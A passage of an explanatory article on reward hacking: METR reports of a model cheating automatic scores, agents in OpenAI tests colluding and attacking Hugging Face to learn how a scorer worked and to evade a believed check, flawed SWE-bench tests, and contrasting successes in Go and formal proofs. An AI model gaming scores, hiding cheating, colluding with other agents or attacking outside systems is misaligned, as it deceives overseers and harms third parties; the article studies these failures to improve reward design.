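The scores came from a test rather than from training, so we can't tell from them how the model learned to cheat. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. But the result matters for reward design because developers often train models on similar automatic scores. A company that used these scores as a reward without checking for cheating would have reinforced the cheating along with the real solutions.

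METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was open enough for people to notice. It would worry more if a later model seemed to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to hide its cheating. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In March 2026, Marklund and colleagues described the recorded cases of reward hacking as typically harmless. But in July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

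METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had contacted one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test.

Many of the agents had tasks that, by accident, were impossible to pass honestly, so they looked for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they worked hard to get past that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents' behavior depended more on their beliefs about the scorer than on what it did, much as the o3 models' honesty depended on what they had read about their grader.

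The kitchen robot would be under similar pressure if somebody asked for bread when there was no flour. If a loaf scores 10 and no loaf scores 0, the robot would score 10 for a convincing fake and 0 for honestly reporting that the flour has run out. The designers could give 5 points for reporting that a job is impossible, but the robot could then earn those points by calling any difficult job impossible. Somebody would have to check its reports, in this case by looking for flour in the cupboard.

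Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gain information for the others, which doesn't fit the idea that each agent was only after its own score. The three researchers who investigated spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. Their account of the motive is the best available, but it could change as more evidence comes out.

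### Tests that reject correct answers

Automatic tests give programming tasks a clear pass-or-fail reward, but they can fail correct programs. Developers have used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems with such tests, to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems and found that at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

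The auditors picked problems that models often failed, so flawed tests were probably more common among those problems than in the rest of the set. Even if every other problem were perfect, the 82 flawed ones would make up about a sixth of the total.

If developers train a model on tests like these, a correct program can receive no reward, and the model gains by guessing what the tests happen to check. METR's tasks had the opposite fault, because automatic scoring could accept work that a person would reject. In both cases the scoring rule was precise but didn't match what people wanted.

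These failures can be hard to see from outside. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), large models that hack their reward rarely fail at the whole task, but instead learn to look good to whatever is scoring them.

### Where a short reward was enough

Despite this record, defenders of simple rewards can point to some of reinforcement learning's greatest successes, in Go, chess, poker and StarCraft. The rewards for these games are at least as short as the one for stacking blocks.

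Knox suggests that it helps if people can say in words what the total reward means. If a program gets 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, its expected total is its probability of winning. If a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, its total is minus the number of steps it took. Both rules add up to something people want. A rule that gives the robot 1 point for every step towards the goal is just as short, but its total only counts those steps, so the robot does best by going back and forth without ever arriving.

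In its match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo made a move that astonished human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues compare this with the upturned block. In both cases the machine found something its designers hadn't expected, but in Go any legal way of winning was a good result.

In formal mathematics, AlphaProof could learn from millions of proofs because a proving system can check whether each step follows from the ones before. This check is much stricter than most software tests, which usually try a program on only a few cases. But somebody still has to translate the theorem correctly into formal language, or the machine could earn full reward for proving the wrong statement.

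Designers' rewards have also worked outside games and proofs, in cooling data centres. The machinery is real and the weather changes, so the setting isn't closed like a Go board. But a meter can record energy use directly, which is close to what the owners want to reduce, and a system that controls only the cooling has few ways to lower the reading without using less energy.

So the length of a reward function matters less than whether the machine can raise its reward more easily than by doing the job. In Go it can't, so a stronger program wins more often. The block-stacking robot had an easier way than stacking. The traffic networks also had a shortcut, but only the larger ones found it, which is why testing with weaker learners can give designers false confidence.

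Designers can close some of these gaps before training starts. Knox advises them to start with the outcomes that separate success from failure, then adjust the weights until the reward ranks outcomes and gambles as people would. He would keep any hints in a separate function, so that designers can see whether the machine is improving at the task or only earning reward from the hints. He also says the field as a whole has no best practices.

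Other remedies work after a flaw has appeared. Krakovna and colleagues note that people can give a reward model more feedback when an agent starts to exploit it. METR's decision to count cheating as failure cut one model's apparent time horizon from over 270 hours to 11.3 hours. But somebody has to recognize the cheating first, which is easy with an upturned block and much harder with a program thousands of lines long that passes all its tests.

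The kitchen robot's reward contains both kinds of input. The cost of dinner is fairly safe, because the household wants to spend less and can check the robot's figures against its bank statement. A photograph of the pie is more like the height of the red block, because varnishing the pie raises the score, just as baking it does.
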